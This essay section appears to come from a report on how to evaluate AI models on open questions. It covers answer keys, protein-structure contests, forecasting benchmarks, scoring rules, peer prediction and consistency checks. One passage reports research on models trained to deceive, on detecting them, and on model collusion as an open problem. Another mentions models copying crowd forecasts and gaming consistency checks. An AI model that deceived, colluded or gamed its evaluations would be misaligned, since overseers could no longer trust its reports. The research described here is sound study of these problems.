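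ProofCouncil did not find the contributors' argument. Instead it proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, a family that appears to be new. The referees judged the proof correct and novel and asked only for minor revisions. An answer key that listed the contributors' result would not have covered it. The most careful test of settled questions had included a partly open one, and the response could be graded only because experts read the argument.

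The method is also running out of room to measure improvement. In October each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, and ProofCouncil solved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved 3%. Part of that gap must come from their requirement that proofs be in Lean, but their test clearly has more room to measure improvement. First Proof's organisers can choose harder problems, and have raised the limit on the length of the human proof from about five pages to eight and then twelve, but they still need problems that somebody has solved and can explain briefly.

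The organisers also need new problems for each round, because once they publish the solutions, a later model can look them up or learn them in training, and its score would no longer be comparable. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Referees must also grade each new system's solutions, which Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described to Howlett as "kind of a painful, thankless task". The next round is due in January 2027.

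### When a settled answer is wrong

The case for using only settled questions depends on their answers staying settled, but even a short answer that seems fixed can be overturned. From the 1920s, the accepted number of chromosomes in a normal human body cell was 48, based on counts by the zoologist Theophilus Painter. In 1956, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better methods of preparing cells and reported 46. An examiner following the textbooks in 1950 would have marked the correct answer, 46, as wrong.

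Defenders can reply that such reversals are rare and slow. The count of 48 chromosomes lasted more than thirty years, whereas the Leipzig questions lost most of their difficulty in about four months. An answer key only has to stay correct while the test is in use, and First Proof uses each set of problems once. They can add that the number of chromosomes never changed. The old key was wrong, and they can argue that mistakes should be fixed by better checking rather than by an entry that says "unknown".

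That is a fair reply to the chromosome example, but it makes the approach depend on checking, which can miss errors. The Leipzig contributors wrote questions in their own fields, worked out full solutions and could inspect one another's entries. The organisers still removed 3 questions after the workshop, and the contributors corrected 4 more answers during later testing. In FrontierMath, a larger mathematics benchmark, the makers found errors in a much bigger share of the problems. In 3 of the 4 Leipzig corrections, GPT-5.5 Pro had already given the corrected answer, which the original key would have marked wrong.

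## The case for waiting until the answer is known

First Proof's organisers had trouble keeping their answers secret. An evaluator who asks about future events avoids this problem, because nobody knows the answers yet. In delayed-resolution grading, the evaluator stores the models' answers and scores them once the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this method the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster.

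People who favour waiting think it avoids the worst faults of the other two approaches. Nobody has to enter "unknown" in an answer key and remember to remove it later, and the test can include questions that no human has answered. Waiting also lets a test credit a model for being right early. For example, a model that answered the Riemann question correctly on 19 November would have received its mark two days later.

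### From question to score

Take Legendre's conjecture about primes between perfect squares. Grading forecasts about it takes five steps:

1. The evaluator writes a question and a resolution rule, which fixes what event settles the question, who decides, and by when. "Will anyone settle Legendre's conjecture?" is too loose. "Will the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified a proof or disproof of Legendre's conjecture by 31 December 2030?" is about right.
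2. The models answer, usually with a probability. The evaluator stores each answer with its date, and nobody can change it afterwards.
3. Everybody waits.
4. When the event happens or the deadline passes, the evaluator resolves the question as yes or no. If the rule turns out not to give an answer, the evaluator voids the question, so that it counts for nobody.
5. The evaluator scores the stored answers.

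Most of the difficulty is in wording the question. A question about the Riemann hypothesis with a deadline of midnight on 20 November would have resolved yes if it required a public proof, but no if it required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute or certification.

### Protein structures since 1994

Structural biologists have tested predictions this way since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory is slow. Every two years, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collect proteins whose shapes are not yet public and release their amino acid sequences. Teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the shapes found by experiment. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes the contest as double-blind,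 because the teams don't know the structures and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging.

In the most famous round, CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 did far better than its rivals. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 laboratory groups from 15 countries offered 65 proteins and protein complexes. The organisers released all of them but later cancelled eight because the experimenters had not solved the structures in time. CASP therefore falls between First Proof and a test made entirely of open questions.

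CASP's assessors can give partial credit. One of their main measures, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. For one part of a protein called JBP3, the best prediction scored 96 out of 100 and the second-best scored 61.

The experimental structure can itself be wrong, as in a documented case from CASP14. Experimenters had determined the structure of a target called T1029 by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which involves inferring a shape from indirect measurements. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes how researchers reanalyzed the same measurements, guided by AlphaFold2's prediction, and produced a revised structure that did better on other quality checks. The structure used for scoring had evidently contained errors, and a prediction would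 have scored lower for avoiding them.

Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021), in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, found something similar for structures determined by electron microscopy. They adjusted the best predictions to fit the microscope data, and some regions then fitted better than the same regions of the reference structure. This is weaker evidence because the predictions had first been adjusted to fit the data.

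Sometimes the predictions helped to produce the answer. Alexander and colleagues mention five targets whose structures experimenters solved by using CASP models. This is good for biology but slightly awkward for grading, because the answer key is no longer fully independent of the predictions. If the predictions are stored, assessors can fix such problems by regrading the predictions whenever a better structure is available.

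### How to score a probability

A plain "yes" can't be nearly right the way a predicted shape can, so most evaluators ask for a probability instead. They then need a rule for scoring that probability against the outcome.

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of "yes" and o is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

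For an example, Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, which carry prizes from the Clay institute. If the resolution rule accepts a certified proof that a mathematician found with a model, the question had resolved yes by 21 November at the latest. Here is how that forecast compares with two invented ones:

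| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The 5% forecast scores very badly, but one result can't show that it was unreasonable, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Evaluators need to average over many questions. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly at the extremes. A forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

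Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is p and reports f. Its expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when f = p.

An evaluator can easily lose this property, for example by replacing the squared distance between f and o with the plain distance. A forecaster who believes 60% then expects a score of 0.48 from reporting 60% but 0.40 from reporting 100%, and since lower scores are better, it does better by exaggerating. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and several related sites was also not proper, and that a forecaster could sometimes expect to gain by entering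 a much higher probability than it believed.

A proper score also handles abstention better than an answer key does. A model with no basis for choosing between yes and no can give a probability of 50%, which scores better than a confident mistake and worse than a confident correct answer. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose a mark for "I don't know".

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continuously applies this method to language models. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question, drawn from nine sources.

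Market questions come from four sites where people bet on or forecast events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One market question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from five sources: ACLED (protests and armed conflict), FRED and DBnomics (economic statistics), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. A question from September 2025 was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later.

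A new set of questions comes out every two weeks. In the original design, each set had 1,000 questions, half of them pairs of simpler questions. Teams received them only 24 hours before their forecasts were due, which left too little time to answer them all by hand. Since a redesign in 2025, each set has had 500 questions.

Models give eight forecasts for each dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. ForecastBench scores each forecast when its date arrives. A market question gets one forecast and may stay open for years. In the original design, the institute gave the forecast on an unresolved market question a provisional score by comparing it with the crowd's latest forecast, then replaced that score with a final one when the question resolved. If a model skipped a dataset question, the institute entered a forecast of 50%.

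For comparison, 39 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions in July 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 even though its prompt included the crowd's forecasts.

The superforecasters have not answered a new set of questions since, so they and the newer models have no questions in common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), describe how the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions to allow for this. On the adjusted scale, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Extending the trend, they expected models to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December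 2025 to January 2028.

It may have happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). So were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values around 0.15. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the market scores on 11 August as 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. These are on the Brier Index, a rescaled score on which always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100.

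A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between the two, which doesn't show that they are equal. The human data are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same caveat and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

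A more awkward problem is that models can copy the market's forecast. The prompts for market questions include a recent one, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Dominus calculates that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by repeating that forecast. The superforecasters saw it too, so comparing models with them isn't obviously unfair, but a good score on market questions is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it appears.

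### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a second live test, FutureEval, that avoids both problems. Professional forecasters answer in every season, and the organisers hide their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. The spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. The organisers combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

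They compare the teams using a score that is 0 when the teams are equal and negative when the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives −0.26 for the summer, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

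Scott Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. It seems safe to say that teams of the best systems equal top humans on short questions, but these two tests don't yet make clear whether AI forecasters beat them.

### Whether it is true and whether anyone will settle it

Results from forecasting tournaments are weak evidence of whether models can answer open questions, because tournaments usually use different questions. "Is Legendre's conjecture true?" has no deadline, so a tournament would use "Will anyone settle Legendre's conjecture by 2030?" instead. A mathematician might give 99% to the first question and 5% to the second without contradicting themselves.

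Suppose a proof arrives in 2029. The mathematician's Brier score is 0.0001 on whether the conjecture is true and 0.9025 on whether it would be settled in time. If nobody proves or disproves it by the end of 2030, the second score is an excellent 0.0025 and the first forecast can't be scored. A tournament would record only the second score, which reflects the mathematician's judgement about how fast research moves and hardly any knowledge of prime numbers.

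Confidence in an answer can be very different from confidence that it will soon be proved. Somebody who gave the 5% forecast for the Millennium Problems was wrong about when a proof would arrive and who or what would find it, but they might have been almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

An evaluator could store answers to "Is this conjecture true?" and score them whenever a proof or disproof appears. This works, but a guess can score almost as well as a discovery. When a conjecture is proved, a model that said 95% because famous conjectures usually turn out to be true gets a squared error of 0.0025, and a model that had a proof and said 100% gets 0. The difference will grow over many questions, as some of the conjectures turn out to be false.

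### Why early results lean towards "yes"

A question such as "Will anyone settle this by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve no only when the deadline passes. If an evaluator scores such questions as they resolve, every result before the deadline will be a yes.

Suppose an evaluator asks this at the start of 2026 about 100 open problems, each of which has a 30% chance of being settled in time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let exactly 30 be settled, six in each year. Three forecasters each give the same probability for every problem:

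| Forecast | Average Brier score at the end of 2027, resolved questions only (12 yes) | Average Brier score after the deadline, all questions (30 yes, 70 no) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

The forecaster who had the probability exactly right ranks last at the end of 2027 and first after the deadline, so an evaluator who published the early ranking would list the forecasters in reverse order.

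*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows the effect with a simulated forecaster who knows every probability exactly, but whose forecasts look too low at every date until the last deadline has passed. The paper also gives a real example, the US Geological Survey's 2008 probabilities of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. One area with a probability below 10% had a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in 2019. That earthquake already makes the forecast look wrong, while the areas where nothing happens can't count in its favour until 2038.

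The bias is visible even when few questions are affected. Lehmann collected all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus as of August 2024. Only 35 had a deadline after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in August 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of "yes" for any given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

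That is a small shift, and Metaculus corrects for it in its public track record. The shift would be much larger in a test made up mostly of open research questions, because nearly all of its questions would be of this kind.

Lehmann's simplest remedy is to count a question only after its scheduled date, even if the answer arrives earlier. In the example, the evaluator would publish nothing until 2031. A better remedy, which he also prefers, is to collect forecasts for several dates at the start. The forecaster who was right would have said 12% for the end of 2027, and the one who said 90% for the whole period might have said 36%. At the end of 2027, all 100 problems have an outcome for that date, 12 yes and 88 no. The forecasters' average scores are 0.106 and 0.163 respectively, so the better forecaster is already ahead three years before the final deadline.

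ForecastBench's dataset questions follow this pattern, with eight fixed dates each, but its market questions don't. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' market score depends on the 57 of their original 90 questions that have resolved. If many of the rest will eventually resolve no, the current score favours whoever leaned towards yes. FutureEval's questions all resolve within a few months, so this bias has little time to build up.

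Voiding needs care for the same reason. A good rule voids a question for a reason unrelated to its answer, such as a statistics office no longer publishing the figure needed to resolve it. Voiding every question still open on scoring day would remove all the questions that would later resolve to "no" and bring back the whole problem. Even CASP's eight cancellations may have introduced some bias. If proteins whose structures are hard to determine by experiment are also harder to predict, cancelling them makes the predictions look slightly better than they are.

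A deadline can't fix this problem when the question is whether a conjecture is true. A single counterexample can refute a false conjecture, and a computer may find it quickly, whereas a true one needs a proof. Imagine 100 conjectures, of which 80 are true, and a forecaster who gives each an 80% chance of being true. Over five years, mathematicians prove eight of the true ones and refute eight of the false ones. Only half of the settled conjectures are true, so the forecaster's average Brier score on them is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

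An evaluator can avoid this by offering three outcomes: proved by 2030, disproved by 2030, and still open. Every question then has an outcome on the scoring date. The evaluator can still compare the first two probabilities to estimate how likely the model would rate the conjecture to be true, but those probabilities also depend on how easy a proof or a counterexample would be to find.

### Slow questions and retired models

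The usual objection to waiting is that it takes too long, because developers replace their models within months and the interesting questions can take years to resolve. ForecastBench's ten-year forecasts from July 2024 fall due in July 2034, when nobody will be choosing between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. Testers have adapted by relying on questions that resolve soon. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. A model that predicts next month's inflation well may be bad at predicting what physicists will have explained by 2035.

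Defenders reply that a model doesn't have to be available when the answer arrives, because its stored forecasts can still be scored. One more market question from the superforecasters' 2024 set resolved in July 2026, and their stored forecasts were scored on it two years after they made them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored old forecasts on a larger scale. In 2022, 169 people gave forecasts about long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute reported that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate.

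The reply is right about the scoring, but a late score is less useful for a model than for a person. Most of those 169 people are still around, and their record helps readers judge what they say next, whereas a retired model's record is weak evidence about its successor. With several years of stored forecasts, evaluators could still check whether the models that were accurate over 30 days were also the accurate ones over three years. If they were, evaluators could rely on the short questions with more confidence.

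Waiting also changes forecasters' incentives. Lehmann points out that someone who cares mainly about early scores can gain by overstating the chance that things will happen soon, even under a proper scoring rule. A developer whose model will be on sale for a year is in that position. Collecting forecasts for fixed dates removes most of this incentive, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to care about scores that arrive after it has stopped selling the model.

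Waiting doesn't help someone who has to choose a model this week. Researchers in that position often test on past events instead, which gives a score immediately but risks testing a model on answers it has already seen.

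## Scoring forecasts before the answer arrives

An evaluator who can't wait for the outcome can score a forecast by comparing it with a market price, the forecasts of a skilled group, other respondents' answers, or the model's own answers to related questions. None of these comparisons measures truth directly, so the case for each depends on how closely its scores track accuracy.

### Comparison with a market or a crowd

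ForecastBench originally calculated its provisional scores on market questions each night as the squared difference between a model's forecast and the crowd's forecast from the day before. Karger and colleagues justify this by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches.

Scoring forecasters by their distance from the crowd works if the crowd's forecast c is the right probability. A forecast f then has an expected Brier score of (f − c)² + c(1 − c), by the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper. The second term is the same for everyone, so ranking forecasters by distance from the crowd gives the same order as ranking them by expected Brier score. If the crowd is wrong, forecasters score better the more closely they share its mistake.

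In the summer, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026. Suppose a crowd still gave 5% on 19 November, then moved to 95% the next day, when Alpöge released his proof.

| Forecast | Provisional score, 19 November | Provisional score, 20 November | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, copied from the crowd | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9025 |
| 50% | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
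| 99%, from a model with a proof | 0.8836 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |

Lower scores are better, so on 19 November the copied forecast looks perfect and the best-informed one looks terrible. When a model skipped a market question, ForecastBench entered the crowd's forecast on the due date as the model's answer, so the model started with a provisional score close to perfect.

The method also needs a crowd worth comparing with. A presidential election has one, but a conjecture in lattice theory probably doesn't.

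### Predicting another group's forecast

Nobody alive today is likely to learn how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two independent groups. Each person's score depends on how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and accurate can predict that median best by trying to work out the truth.

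Each forecaster also has to expect the others to make an effort. In the paper's example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths. They could all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million, all do a quick search and write 100 million, or all write 0. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. But if one forecaster always does the modelling, and the other two know this and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, only 500 million remains stable.

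To test whether the method reduces accuracy, the researchers tried it on ten ordinary questions about 30 June 2021, such as that day's oil price. In early June, 1,284 people answered them. The Brier group could win money for a good Brier score, the reciprocal group could win it for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win it only by lottery. On a standardised scale on which lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

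Most people paid to match the superforecasters seem to have given their own best guess, which is what the method is meant to elicit, without thinking much about what superforecasters would say. Their median answer for the number of earthquakes that day was 133, compared with 130 for people paid for accuracy and 180 for the superforecasters. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the three figures were about 122,000, 118,000 and 75,000. A language model trained on many such scores might well learn to imitate the superforecasters instead of giving its own best guess.

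The second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many US COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or policy bundles would prevent. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

The forecasters agreed on the ranking, but their forecasts were not accurate. Their median forecast for total US deaths in 2020, with no change in policy, was 280,000, but the reported figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by late September. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, although the orders they studied were often less strict. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents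 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at about 15%.

### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, in which a respondent's score depends on how their answer relates to other people's. The best-known form is the Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores ln(x/y), where x is the share of respondents who gave it and y is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share. A further term rewards accurate predictions.

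Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −0.14 |
| No | 35% | 25% | +0.34 |

When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the minority who correctly answer "no" get the better score. They know the capital is Harrisburg but expect many others to say Philadelphia, so they, like the "yes" voters, predict a large "yes" vote. "No" then turns out to be more common than people predicted.

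Respondents have an incentive to be honest because they treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Someone who holds an opinion should expect it to be a little more common than the average respondent predicts. If many respondents all reason this way from the same starting beliefs, each expects an honest answer to score best.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tests this with questionnaires about whether people recognised brand names and scientific terms, one-third of which did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the nonexistent items, and people paid by their scores made fewer such claims. This is good evidence about honesty, but honest answers can still be wrong.

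Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to look for correct answers, choosing whichever answer was more common than people predicted. MIT News reported in 2017 that this method produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, on questions including state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices.

So the truth serum doesn't simply reward agreement, and a well-informed minority can win. But suppose only 1 respondent in 100 says that a conjecture is false. If the average prediction for that answer was 2%, the score is ln(0.01/0.02), or −0.69. If it was 0.5%, the score is +0.69. In both cases, the score is the same whether the respondent has a counterexample or is a crank.

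*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, then estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The expert can be tiny. If reading A's answer raises the expert's probability for B's answer from 10% to 30%, A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1.

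The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used peer prediction scores to train it to answer honestly again. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In a separate test of identifying deceptive models, direct judges did worse than chance when the models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

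These results are impressive, but all 37,079 questions had known answers, which the researchers hid from the scoring. The deceptive models had also been trained or told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for a model if the others are honest and they all start with the same beliefs. They show that a large and varied pool of models can roughly make up for differences in belief, but they leave collusion as an open problem. Even without colluding, models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, which would make those mistakes easy to predict.

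### Probabilities that cannot all be right

An evaluator can check a model's forecasts for consistency, without needing another forecaster, by asking it several logically related questions and looking for probabilities that can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that a failed check proves at least one of the answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about future events. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1 in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On Bayes' rule, which relates conditional probabilities, GPT-4's rate was 58.8% and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 68.6%, a much smaller improvement.

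Take a model that gives these forecasts about Legendre's conjecture:

- Someone will prove it by the end of 2030: 30%.
- Nobody will prove it by then: 80%.
- If someone does, an AI system will have found the proof: 80%.
- Someone will prove it by then and an AI system will have found the proof: 15%.

The first two forecasts should add up to 100% but add up to 110%. We can turn the excess into a score by treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone who sells the model one ticket on each forecast collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, for a guaranteed profit of $0.10.

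The fourth forecast should equal the first times the third, 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%, but the model gave 15%. A trader can exploit this inconsistency with three bets, one of which is a conditional ticket that is refunded if there is no proof.

| Bet | Proof, found by AI | Proof, not found by AI | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "proof, found by AI" at $0.15 | +0.85 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sell "found by AI, if there is a proof" at $0.80 | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 |
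| Sell 0.8 of a ticket on "proof" at $0.30 per ticket | −0.56 | −0.56 | +0.24 |
| Total | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

The trader makes $0.09 whatever happens, which is the gap between 24% and 15%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar measure of guaranteed profit, but with a logarithmic rule that penalises errors near 0 and 100% more heavily. For a question and its negation, with forecasts a and b, the measure is −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)). The forecasts of 30% and 80% above give 0.013, just over the 0.01 threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give 0.057.

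They applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight models, then compared the violations with Brier scores on resolved questions. One set of questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last row gives the correlation for errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

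| Measure | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional (the 24% check above) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU errors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The 0.92 is striking, but it is the best of ten checks on a limited selection of forecasters. All ten together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, which suggests that much of the correlation comes from stronger models being better at everything. (A second consistency measure in the same paper did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.)

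Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails include both conditional checks, which it fails because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On the news questions, those three checks were the best predictors of accuracy. An evaluator who can run only a few checks should probably choose ones that a constant 50% forecast fails.

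Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found an even closer relationship between consistency and accuracy in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and measured consistency by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. The models' ranking by consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score. Consistency varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

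In the same study, adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold, so a consistency score partly reflects how the evaluator writes the prompt.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's probabilities to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks they used, but its accuracy and its results on other checks didn't reliably improve. Training for accuracy may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although consistency was not the target. It also describes proposals to reward consistency during training, which would risk teaching models to pass the checks without learning anything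 about the world.

### When only one forecaster has the answer

Comparing forecasts with a crowd's and reciprocal scoring both reward a forecaster for agreeing with other people, and peer prediction often does too. This is a serious defect for open questions, because a model that finds the answer first disagrees with everyone else.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues consider a mild version of the problem, in which a forecaster has read a useful article in a language that few others know. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the information and expect the other team to have it too. But if the forecaster has discovered a new proof, and each of the 50 has only a 0.1% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 95%, and the forecaster's best strategy is to ignore the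 proof.

Consistency checks don't penalise the discoverer, but they also don't penalise a model that is confident in the wrong answer. A model that gave the Riemann hypothesis a 1% chance of being true and a 99% chance of being false on 19 November would have passed the negation check perfectly. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

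The most common reply is that these scores are provisional. In the Millennium Problem example, the model with a proof has a bad score on 19 November and an almost perfect one after resolution. This reply is enough for anyone who reads only the final scores, but a developer may also care about the early ones, which changes what its model should report. If the provisional score has weight w and the final score 1 − w, the best report is wc + (1 − w)p, where c is the crowd's forecast (assumed to stay fixed) and p is the model's own probability. With equal weights, a crowd forecast of 5% and a model probability of 99%, the best report is 52%. An evaluator can avoid this incentive by publishing provisional scores for information and basing rankings and prizes only on final ones.

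That remedy isn't available for questions that never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. For these questions, supporters of reciprocal scoring can point to the control group, which had no incentive to be accurate and did worse. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency predicts accuracy over years as well as over a few months.

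A discoverer can also shorten the wait by showing its work. Alpöge's proof was public for a day before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, and anyone with enough computing power could run the checker. Forecasters who followed the news had good reason to update before the question resolved, so the 99% forecast would have started to do better straight away in a nightly comparison with the crowd. If the model had given only its probability, the crowd would have had little reason to change its forecast.

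## The case for checking the solution instead of matching a key

To check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people needed a precise statement of the hypothesis and a program that could check each step of the argument, but no answer key. Some evaluators want to grade models the same way. People often know how to check a solution before anyone has found one, so an evaluator can store a test for solutions instead of entering "unknown" in a key and remembering to change it.

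If each of the four models that answered the Riemann question has to submit a proof, the prover gets 1 and the abstainer, the guesser and the fabricator get 0. The prover gets its mark at once, and all four marks are the same on 19 November, on 21 November and ten years later, because the check doesn't depend on what mathematicians know at the time. But a model that admits it is stuck gets the same 0 as the fabricator, so this kind of test measures discovery and is almost useless for measuring honesty.

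### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

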